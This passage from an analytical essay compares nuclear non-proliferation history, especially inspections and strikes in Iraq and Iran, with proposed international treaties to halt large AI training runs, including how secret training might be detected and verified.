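A halt to large training runs would be formally fairer, since the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 10²⁴ FLOP, would apply to American and Brazilian companies alike. But their draft would let people keep using existing models, and leading companies have already trained many above the limit. The halt's start date would therefore work like 1 January 1967 in the nuclear treaty. Companies that had trained a powerful model before that date could keep selling access to it, and nobody else could legally catch up. The two-member council would also leave every other government without a vote. Drafters could reduce the companies' advantage by requiring them to sell access on the same terms everywhere, but this would make the models easier to misuse.

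Unequal limits on AI would probably cause more resentment than unequal limits on nuclear weapons. Renouncing nuclear weapons costs a country little income, and most governments never wanted them. Many governments see AI as a source of growth, and limits on it would also affect their companies and universities. They would also benefit less from their neighbours' restraint than they do under the nuclear treaty, unless they believed that a training run anywhere could endanger everyone.

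The dispute over peaceful nuclear help would be harder to settle for AI, because the chips that run models for a hospital can also train them. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision used for training, and a real run might achieve 40 percent of that. The 50,000 chips that the 2025 rule allowed a middle-tier country could therefore reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would need about five years. Any promise of chips to poorer countries would have to come with monitoring of how the chips are used. Access to models over the internet is easier to withdraw than chips, so it would give suppliers the sort of hold that Miller describes.

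### What poorer countries ask for

A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. It also found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on AI governance. It recommended a global fund to pay for computing, data and training, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has since suggested $3 billion for it. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 backed a $60 billion fund for their continent.

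These are requests for access, and nobody has yet offered to grant them in return for restraint. But some of the countries involved have something to trade. American chip controls work badly unless governments such as Malaysia's report what their data centres import, and a halt would need the same help from every country with a large cluster. Robichaud notes that the nuclear regime became strong only after three decades and shocks such as India's test and Iraq's secret programme. Countries that joined early had little power to demand better terms later, especially after 1995. Governments that host data centres would do better to ask for good terms before a halt begins, with amounts and dates that anyone can check, like those of the rich countries' fund under the Montreal Protocol. A promise to share the benefits of AI in good faith would be as hard to enforce as Article VI.

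## Do inspections prevent wars or supply reasons for them? Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted its inspections, but it was secretly working on a nuclear bomb. Other governments learned how far the work had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council then imposed much harsher controls, with inspectors who could go almost anywhere and economic sanctions that would stay until Iraq had disarmed. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded because of weapons that Iraq no longer had.

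### What the inspectors destroyed

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme and every missile that could fly more than 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq lied to both at first. That summer it also destroyed many of its weapons in secret and kept few records, so it could never fully prove that they were gone.

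By 1998 UNSCOM had overseen the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients for making more. In 1996 it demolished a plant that had made anthrax and that Iraq had passed off as an animal-feed factory. The inspectors had help from a defector, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes. When he fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq handed over a large archive. Kamel also told the inspectors that in 1991 he had ordered all the weapons destroyed. American officials later cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq had hidden, but seldom mentioned that he had said this.

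UNSCOM relied on foreign intelligence services for spy-plane photographs and tips about where to look. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American agents had used the inspection teams as cover for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army, without telling UNSCOM.

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and during 1998 it stopped cooperating with them in stages. On 16 December UNSCOM withdrew its teams, and American and British aircraft began four days of bombing. The military analyst William Arkin counted 100 targets, of which 13 were weapons facilities and 49 belonged to Saddam's government and security forces. The spying and the bombing gave Saddam a good excuse to keep inspectors out, which he did for almost four years. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), a British investigation led by the retired civil servant John Chilcot, records that by late 2000 British intelligence thought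 oil smuggling had left him under little pressure to negotiate.

### Sanctions and a rigged survey

The sanctions began in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and stopped nearly all of Iraq's trade. Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food, and the bombing of 1991 wrecked its power, water and sewage systems. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) describes a fall in national income per person from around $3,500 to under $700.

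In 1999 the UN children's agency, Unicef, surveyed about 24,000 households in the centre and south of the country, which Saddam controlled, and 14,000 in the Kurdish north, which he did not. In the centre and south, the survey showed deaths of children under five rising from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef said that 500,000 fewer children would have died if the progress of the 1980s had continued.

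The rise in child deaths almost certainly did not happen. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the Unicef figures with three large surveys done after the invasion. Each asked women about all the children they had ever had, so the answers also cover the 1990s. All three put the child death rate for 1995 to 2000 at about 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise in 1991. Saddam's government had supplied the interviewers for Unicef's survey in the centre and south, and Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that it rigged the results to get the sanctions lifted. An earlier survey in Baghdad had a similar problem. It led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths, but when researchers went back with outside supervisors, many mothers did not confirm the deaths it had recorded.

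Both supporters and opponents of the war used the false figure. Opponents cited it as a warning of what more violence would do to Iraqi children. Tony Blair, the British prime minister at the time of the invasion, told the Chilcot inquiry in 2010 that removing Saddam had cut child deaths from 130 per 1,000 to 40. Dyson and Cetorelli find no substantial fall after 2003.

*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the campaign group GICJ, rejects their study and recalls that Iraqis held funerals for children almost daily. That memory is compatible with the lower figure of 40 deaths per 1,000 births. Blair equated 130 deaths per 1,000 with about 90,000 dead children a year, which implies some 690,000 births. With that many births, 40 deaths per 1,000 still means about 75 dead children a day.

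Sanctions made Iraqis much poorer and probably cost some lives, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. The bombing, the debts from Iraq's earlier war with Iran and Saddam's own rule all did damage over the same years, while food rationing and smuggling softened the effect. The sanctions also held back Iraq's nuclear programme. British intelligence judged that Iraq could not obtain a nuclear weapon while they remained effective, and postwar investigators found that its ability to restart the programme had steadily decayed.

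### The removal of José Bustani

Early in 2002 Iraq still had no inspectors. José Bustani headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. He wanted Iraq to join, and told Mother Jones (2002) that Iraq's membership would have opened a door to the return of inspectors and a peaceful solution. The American representative to the OPCW called this a misrepresentation and said the United States would be very happy for Iraq to join, though not as a substitute for UN inspections.

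The United States had supported Bustani's re-election in 2000. In 2002 John Bolton, an American under-secretary of state, came to Bustani's office and gave him 24 hours to resign, according to Bustani's account in the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. Bustani refused. On 22 April the member states removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget and that, according to an OPCW official, it had hinted it would withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed.

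The American charges against Bustani included financial mismanagement, trying to dismiss his deputy, and offering his inspectors for Iraq against the wishes of member states. He blamed the organisation's money troubles on a budget that Washington had kept too low. Bob Rigg, a former aide, told the Sun Journal that the Americans doubted the OPCW would produce the findings they wanted. In July 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled Bustani's removal unlawful.

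Bustani's removal probably did not cause the war. Iraq let UN inspectors back in seven months later, with a wider remit than his inspectors would have had, and the invasion still went ahead. But his removal showed the heads of other inspectorates that a large contributor could get them dismissed.

### Aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA believed the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. In October 2002 the agencies told policymakers Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and most of them called the tubes "compelling evidence". Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, had already said on television that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear weapons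 programmes.

A commission that President Bush set up in 2004, under the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, went through this evidence in detail. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* lists what the agencies knew or could easily have found out:

- The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in a small Iraqi artillery rocket, which Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.
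- They made poor centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to produce one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. No country trying to build a bomb had ever run so many.
- The agencies treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how much the purchase mattered. An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for tubes made to looser specifications.

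The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were for rockets, as did the State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA. According to AlterNet's *We Told You So* (2005), Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said in January 2003 that Iraq would have had to order the wrong tubes on purpose and then spend a great deal of time and money reworking them.

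The army's rocket specialists misled the others by calling the tubes a poor choice for rockets without knowing the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had used as its model, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

It did look odd that Iraq demanded very precise tubes from abroad while accepting cruder local ones for the same rocket. Postwar investigators attributed this to bad management and to engineers who feared blame for inaccurate rockets. Even the Department of Energy believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on its other purchases and the reassembly of its scientists. The commission's criticism is that the question about the tubes was technical and the agencies had the means to answer it.

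### Uranium from Niger

A foreign intelligence service told the Americans that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrated uranium ore. The October 2002 assessment therefore described Iraq as vigorously trying to buy uranium in Africa, but left the claim out of its main conclusions. The State Department's analysts found the claim highly dubious. Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador whom the CIA had sent to Niger in February 2002, had also doubted that any sale took place. In October the CIA persuaded the White House to take the claim out of a presidential speech. But in January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought uranium from Africa.

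Documents describing the deal had reached the American embassy in Rome in October. The IAEA did not receive copies until February, and it soon established that they were forged. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. ElBaradei reported this to the Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion.

British officials maintained that they had other evidence, and a British review in 2004 called Bush's sentence well founded. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to search for weapons after the invasion, found no sign that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It did find a 2001 document in which Iraqi diplomats in Nairobi turned down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium.

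### Curveball

Almost everything American agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons factories came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated about a hundred reports of what he said without vetting him. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the factories to the Security Council and cited an eyewitness.

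Doubts had reached the CIA by then. Tyler Drumheller, who ran its European operations, said he had passed on a German warning, but his superiors disputed this. The one American official known to have met Curveball saw a draft of Powell's speech and objected. His superior replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had said, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. Nobody told Powell about these doubts, though he was trying to remove weak claims from the speech.

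Three days after Powell spoke, UN inspectors visited the warehouse that Curveball had described. They found no trace of mobile laboratories, and a wall blocked the route he said the trucks took. In 2011 Curveball admitted to The Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam.

The three claims failed for different reasons, but the commission found the same habit behind all three. Analysts began with a reasonable guess that Iraq was hiding weapons, as it had before 1991. They had badly underestimated its nuclear programme then and were determined not to be fooled again. Over time they came to treat the guess as a presumption and to ask for proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

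### The inspectors return

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Inspectors were at work by the end of the month. The IAEA again handled nuclear matters, and a new body, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handled everything else. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads and a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that flew slightly further than the rules allowed. Iraq began to destroy the missiles. Blix later said that his teams had visited many sites that intelligence services had suggested and found something at only three, none of it related to the forbidden weapons.

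On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei reported no indication that Iraq had resumed nuclear work. Blix said that Iraq was cooperating more actively and that he needed months, not weeks or years, to finish. Blair had wanted to give Saddam a list of specific tests with a deadline, but the United States had not agreed. The American government had its own timetable, and by early March it would not let the inspections continue. The invasion began on 20 March.

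### How much a clean inspection should count

Suppose 100 countries looked as suspicious as Iraq did in 2002, and 80 of them had hidden weapons. Inspectors visit each country once, with a 60 percent chance of finding weapons where they exist, so they find weapons in 48 of the 80 countries and miss them in 32. They also find nothing in the 20 countries without weapons, so 52 countries pass, 32 of which have weapons. Passing therefore lowers the probability that a country has hidden weapons from 80 percent to 32 ÷ 52, or about 62 percent.

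If a second and third round each have an independent 60 percent chance of detecting a guilty country, only about five of the 25 countries that pass every round are guilty, so the probability that any one of them is guilty is about 20 percent. The table shows how this probability depends on how good the inspectors are.

| Clean rounds | 60% chance of finding weapons in each | 20% chance | No chance, because concealment is perfect |
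|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 62% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 20% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 4% | 57% | 80% |

The last column is close to how the British and American governments reasoned. The Iraq Inquiry found that British intelligence attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things, and that neither the intelligence committee nor the policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq had no weapons. If a government assumes perfect concealment, it learns nothing from inspections and has no reason to wait for more.

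Some American analysts treated Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, and so as further evidence of guilt. But a denial is evidence of guilt only if guilty countries deny accusations more often than innocent ones do. Both deny them, so Iraq's denials should not have affected the analysts' assessment.

These numbers are illustrative, and assuming that the rounds are independent overstates how much inspections reveal. If Iraq had a hiding place that inspectors could never reach, repeated visits elsewhere would not help. Suppose that 24 of the 80 guilty countries have one. Even after endless clean rounds, those 24 remain alongside the 20 innocent countries, so the probability of guilt never falls below about 55 percent. A government could reasonably have still had some suspicion at the end of March 2003, but not the certainty it had before the inspectors arrived.

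The danger also depended on what Iraq could do with any weapons it had. Robin Cook, who resigned from Blair's cabinet on 17 March, had seen much the same intelligence as his colleagues and thought Iraq probably had some biological toxins and battlefield chemical shells. He opposed the war anyway, because Iraq had held such weapons since the 1980s and could not use them against a distant city.

### Why Saddam left room for doubt

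The Iraq Survey Group worked in Iraq for more than a year. In October 2003 its first head, David Kay, reported remnants of programmes and some secret laboratories, but no weapons. Its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), published under his successor, Charles Duelfer, concludes that Iraq had mostly destroyed its banned weapons in 1991 and had never restarted its nuclear programme. Duelfer thought that Saddam wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild, though he found no written plan to do so. Bush cited this intention to justify the war, although before the invasion he and Blair had spoken of weapons that already existed.

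According to RFE/RL, Duelfer found that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat by Iran in the 1980s, and that chemical and biological weapons had deterred the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. After his capture he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out.

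The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer gives bluffing less weight. Using Iraqi records, she argues that Saddam faced a cheater's dilemma, in which every admission of an old lie made foreigners suspect he was still hiding something. Lower-level officials had also destroyed papers or concealed past work out of fear, and the government struggled to make them cooperate when it finally wanted them to.

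American policy gave Saddam Hussein little reason to cooperate with the inspectors. From 1997, officials said that the sanctions would probably stay while he was in power, whatever the inspectors found, and in 1998 Congress made his removal an official aim. Full disclosure would have shown Iran that Iraq was weak and might have gained him nothing.

### Counting the dead

Estimates of how many Iraqis died in the war differ more than tenfold for the same years because researchers used different methods. Iraq Body Count, a volunteer project, adds up civilian deaths that appear in press, hospital and morgue records, so it misses unreported deaths. Household surveys ask a sample of families who has died and scale up the answers. Gilbert Burnham and colleagues published the highest estimate in The Lancet in 2006. The World Health Organization and the Iraqi government published a much larger survey,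 the Iraq Family Health Survey, in 2008. Another survey, by Amy Hagopian and colleagues, covers a longer period.

| Estimate | Period | Deaths | Households asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | March 2003 to June 2006 | About 48,000 civilians, by violence | None |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | March 2003 to June 2006 | 151,000 by violence (104,000 to 223,000) | 9,345 |
| Burnham and colleagues | March 2003 to July 2006 | 601,000 by violence (426,000 to 794,000) | 1,849 |
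| Hagopian and colleagues | March 2003 to mid-2011 | 405,000 more than expected, from all causes (48,000 to 751,000) | 2,000 |

Burnham's team found about 300 violent deaths in its sample, so each one represents roughly 2,000 in its estimate. A small bias in which streets the interviewers chose could therefore change the total greatly. Critics argued that the interviewers had favoured homes near main roads, where bombs were more common. Burnham also refused to give a professional association of pollsters full details of his methods. The larger survey is more reliable, though it could not reach some of the most violent districts and had to estimate deaths there. Its figure of about 150,000 deaths in the first three years is the best available, and the killing continued at a high rate for at least another year.

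Other Iraqis did most of the killing, in an insurgency and a civil war that followed the collapse of the state. The invasion caused that collapse, so the decision to invade was largely responsible for these deaths. About 4,500 American and 179 British troops also died. British intelligence had warned that the war would increase the threat from al-Qaeda, and Eliza Manningham-Buller, who led the domestic security service at the time, told the Chilcot inquiry that the threat did increase as a result.

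### Did the control regime cause the war?

On one reading, the control regime itself led to the war. The UN resolutions gave Iraq a list of legal duties, and failing to meet any of them was a breach. Iraq could not meet them all because it had destroyed weapons without keeping records. UNSCOM's figures for the material Iraq had not accounted for were rough extrapolations, and British officials warned that nobody could be certain how much had existed. Ministers still used the figures to judge Iraq's honesty.

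Iraq's breaches were also the basis of the British legal case for war. The attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, argued that a breach revived the permission to use force that the Security Council had given in 1990. To complete the argument, he asked whether it was unequivocally Blair's view that Iraq was in breach, and Blair's office confirmed the next day that it was. Countries outside such a regime were safer in this respect. British intelligence considered Iran, Libya and North Korea more worrying proliferators than Iraq, but none of them was subject to a series of Security Council resolutions that an invader could cite.

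The other reading is that the inspection regime had worked and the United States overrode it. Iraq had no stockpiles and no nuclear programme, and the inspectors were getting more cooperation when they had to leave. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'* concludes that the inspectors had been right. The Iraq Inquiry found that Bush had decided at the end of 2001 to pursue a change of government in Iraq, almost a year before inspectors returned, and that the invasion was not a last resort.

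The second reading fits the evidence better. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed American policy, although Iraq's weapons had hardly changed. But inspectors were making progress in 2003 partly because American troops were gathering on Iraq's borders. France, Germany and Russia acknowledged this when they proposed more inspections backed by a continued military build-up. The build-up that made Iraq cooperate also made war hard to avoid, because a large army cannot wait in the desert indefinitely.

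The first reading still explains part of what happened. The regime did not create the American wish to remove Saddam, but it gave that wish a legal form and enabled Britain to take part. Bush might well have invaded without the resolutions, but Blair, whose legal advisers said regime change alone was not a lawful aim, probably could not have joined him.

Whether or not the weapons were a pretext for war, most officials apparently believed Iraq had them. They sent troops into battle with protective suits and then spent more than a year looking for the stockpiles. The Robb-Silberman commission found no political pressure on analysts to change their judgements, but SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* notes that the commission admitted it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

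A sincere belief can still be a pretext if the people who hold it have other reasons to act and would act without it. The best evidence that the belief was a pretext here is that the timetable for war did not change when the inspectors' findings did. The case is weaker for Blair, who wanted more time for inspections and a second UN vote but accepted the American dates when he could not get them.

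### What an accusation of secret AI training would rest on

Under a treaty to halt large training runs, an accusation of cheating would have to rest on evidence much like that against Iraq. Advanced chips, like the tubes, have two uses. An intelligence agency might show that a data centre in the Gulf could train a banned model, but it would also have to show that the centre was not simply serving customers.

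Missing chips would raise suspicion, as Iraq's missing chemicals did. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips smuggled into China is more than a hundred times wider than the 10,000 chips that a secret training run might need. China could honestly account for every chip it knew of and still be suspected of hiding others.

Insiders would matter more in AI inspections than they did in Iraq, because code leaves less for satellites to photograph. Some would tell the truth, but others might lie to get asylum, money or a change of government, as Curveball did. Computer logs are also easier to forge than a minister's letter.

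In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, made a small accusation of this kind. He said on television, without offering evidence, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about because of the export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon estimated that DeepSeek did have access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation, but that many were versions Nvidia had made for legal sale in China. The accusation was therefore largely wrong, although the number was plausible. It did not lead to an attack, but no treaty then treated such a claim as grounds for force.

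Inspections of AI laboratories would also take longer to clear an innocent country. Chemical plants and missiles are hard to remove overnight, while a laboratory could stop a training run and delete the files within hours of hearing that inspectors were coming. If each visit had only a 20 percent chance of catching a guilty laboratory, five clean visits would lower an 80 percent suspicion only to 57 percent. Suspicious governments could say the laboratory had erased the evidence, which would often be possible. Permanent monitoring inside data centres would work better than visits, but only at sites inspectors knew about.

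MIRI's model treaty requires only "credible evidence" before an attack. That standard would not have prevented the invasion of Iraq, because most American intelligence agencies regarded Iraq's aluminium tubes as compelling evidence. The risk of attack would depend more on who was accused than on the standard of evidence. China, which has nuclear weapons, is unlikely to be invaded over a suspicious data centre, but a small country hosting someone else's chips would be in much more danger from the same evidence.

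## Does military enforcement stop a programme? Iraq in 1981 and Iran since 2025

A government that suspects a rival of secret weapons work can bomb the suspected reactor or laboratory instead of invading. Such an attack is a preventive strike if the weapon does not exist yet or nobody is about to use it. Israel carried out the best-known one in 1981, when it destroyed an Iraqi reactor. Since June 2025, Israel and the United States have bombed Iran on a far larger scale. Some proposals for controlling AI rely on similar attacks on data centres, or the threat of them.

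### The raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. Iraq had wanted a type of reactor that could make enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France did not supply it. Israel still expected Iraq to use the French reactor for weapons. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, had publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic bomb. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started operating, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

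Israel said the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade, and Ehud Barak, a former prime minister, later put the delay at up to 15 years. These claims assume that the reactor would soon have given Iraq a bomb. Reiter tests this assumption in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) by collecting estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Even an advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

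| Source of the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

All four estimates assume that nobody stopped Iraq. French technicians worked at the site constantly, and international inspectors were due to visit at least monthly. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. If the French had noticed, they could have cut off the fuel.

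*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields) describes interviews with Iraqi scientists that suggest Iraq's effort before the raid was directionless and disorganised. After the raid, Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while Iraqi scientists learned to enrich uranium elsewhere.

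According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. The growth is better established than the numbers, since much of the testimony comes from former Iraqi scientists who contradict each other. They also disagree about whether Iraq was already trying to build a bomb before the raid. One of them, Khidhir Hamza, wrote that Saddam had ordered one in December 1979. If so, the raid interrupted a weapons programme rather than creating one. But a former inspector who had worked with him came to think Hamza exaggerated.

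A strike can delay a bomb and still make one more likely. Suppose a country has a 20 percent chance of trying to build a bomb, which would take five years. A strike doubles that time to ten years but frightens the country's leaders, raising the chance that they try to 60 percent. Eight years later the strike looks like a success, because the chance that the country has a bomb is zero instead of 20 percent. After 12 years, however, the chance is 60 percent instead of 20 percent. The strike helps only if something else stops the programme before the ten years are up.

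Iraq's programme continued after the 1981 strike. Inspectors dismantled it after Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. Reiter cites an estimate that Iraq would otherwise have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

### Syria and the wider record

Israel's second strike on a reactor was more successful. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. Syria cleared the site and never rebuilt the reactor. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the extremist group Islamic State later captured the area, so the raid may have kept the group from capturing a reactor.

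*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks caused only modest delays to the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because the bombers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The evidence for the peacetime delays is thin. According to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), only the raids on Iraq and Syria took place in peacetime, and historians still dispute what the Iraq raid achieved.

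Kreps and Fuhrmann also noticed that strikes worked best long before any threat was imminent, when they are hardest to justify under international law. Braut-Hegghammer offers a reason in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief. A country that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the technology can replace what it lost and has a new reason to want a deterrent. She put Iran in the second group and warned that an attack could lead it to build a bomb sooner.

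### How the agreement with Iran ended

Under the 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to at most 3.67 percent. Iran also gave inspectors wider access, and the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA had certified that Iran was complying. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. From 2019 Iran broke the limits one after another. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent, which is close to bomb grade and far above what power stations use, and it stopped applying the agreement's stricter inspection rules.

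On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board of 35 governments found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next morning. Iran says the finding prepared the way for the attack. The finding probably helped Israel's case, but Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said afterwards that he had ordered preparations in November 2024.

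The IAEA's board had not found that Iran was building a bomb. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said during the fighting that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. Israel claimed to have evidence of secret work on weapon parts. It also argued that a country with so much highly enriched uranium could finish a bomb before anyone had time to react.

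American aircraft joined in on 22 June and dropped their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordo and Natanz. The fighting lasted 12 days and killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. Early intelligence reports estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by several months or, at best, a few years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025).

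The second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026) says the aims were to change the regime and end the nuclear programme using air power alone. Ifri's *Fury from the Skies* reports nearly 19,000 sorties against some 24,000 targets in 40 days. Sources differ on the extent of strikes on nuclear sites. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) says nuclear facilities were hit again, while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026) says there have been no major strikes on them since 2025.

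A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June, but the memorandum soon broke down in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil used to pass through the strait. Ships have since struck mines there, and the American navy is blockading Iran's ports.

### Iran in December 2026

The IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. Since February 2026 its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, which the strikes did not damage. On the day Israel first attacked, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

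Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspectors might return safely to damaged buildings. Grossi said on 18 November in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) that Iran now wants a wider political settlement first. CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* reports that Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement and would keep up the blockade for as long as necessary.

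Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of its parliament have drafted bills to leave, and on 23 November the chairman of the parliament's security committee said parliament would pass one quickly once the state decided to withdraw. TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports no such decision. Iran's dispute with the United States had already contributed to the failure of the treaty's review conference in May.

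The American, British, French and German governments say that no country may suspend its inspection duties on its own authority, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The Times of Israel reports that they also say nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. In September the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. But Russia and China, which have vetoes there, agree with Iran that inspections can fully resume only when the attacks and threats have ended.

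Israel's position goes back to 1981, when Prime Minister Menachem Begin resolved that no hostile neighbour would get nuclear weapons. Iran's leaders have called for Israel's destruction and have armed groups that attack it, and Israel does not think it could survive misjudging their intentions. A commentary in the Bulletin, *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026), calls the second war a tragedy of Tehran's own making.

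Iran says its programme is peaceful and that it has kept to the IAEA's rules. The United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, bombed plants that were open to inspectors, and Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, as saying that the agency probably wants to visit the bombed sites to find out how well American weapons worked. The IAEA denies serving either side, but its reports would show an attacker which halls had survived. Iraq had a similar worry in the 1990s, when American agents were in fact using the inspection teams there to spy.

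### What the strikes achieved

Grossi said in late October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. This is the best evidence that the strikes worked. The sixteen months since the strikes are already longer than the most pessimistic early estimates of the delay, and Fuhrmann and Kreps had expected in 2012 that Iran could rebuild fairly quickly. But Iran may have left the plants unrepaired because it fears another attack, not because it is unable to repair them. Satellites would also miss a small hidden plant, and Iran would need only a small one because it already has uranium enriched to 60 percent.

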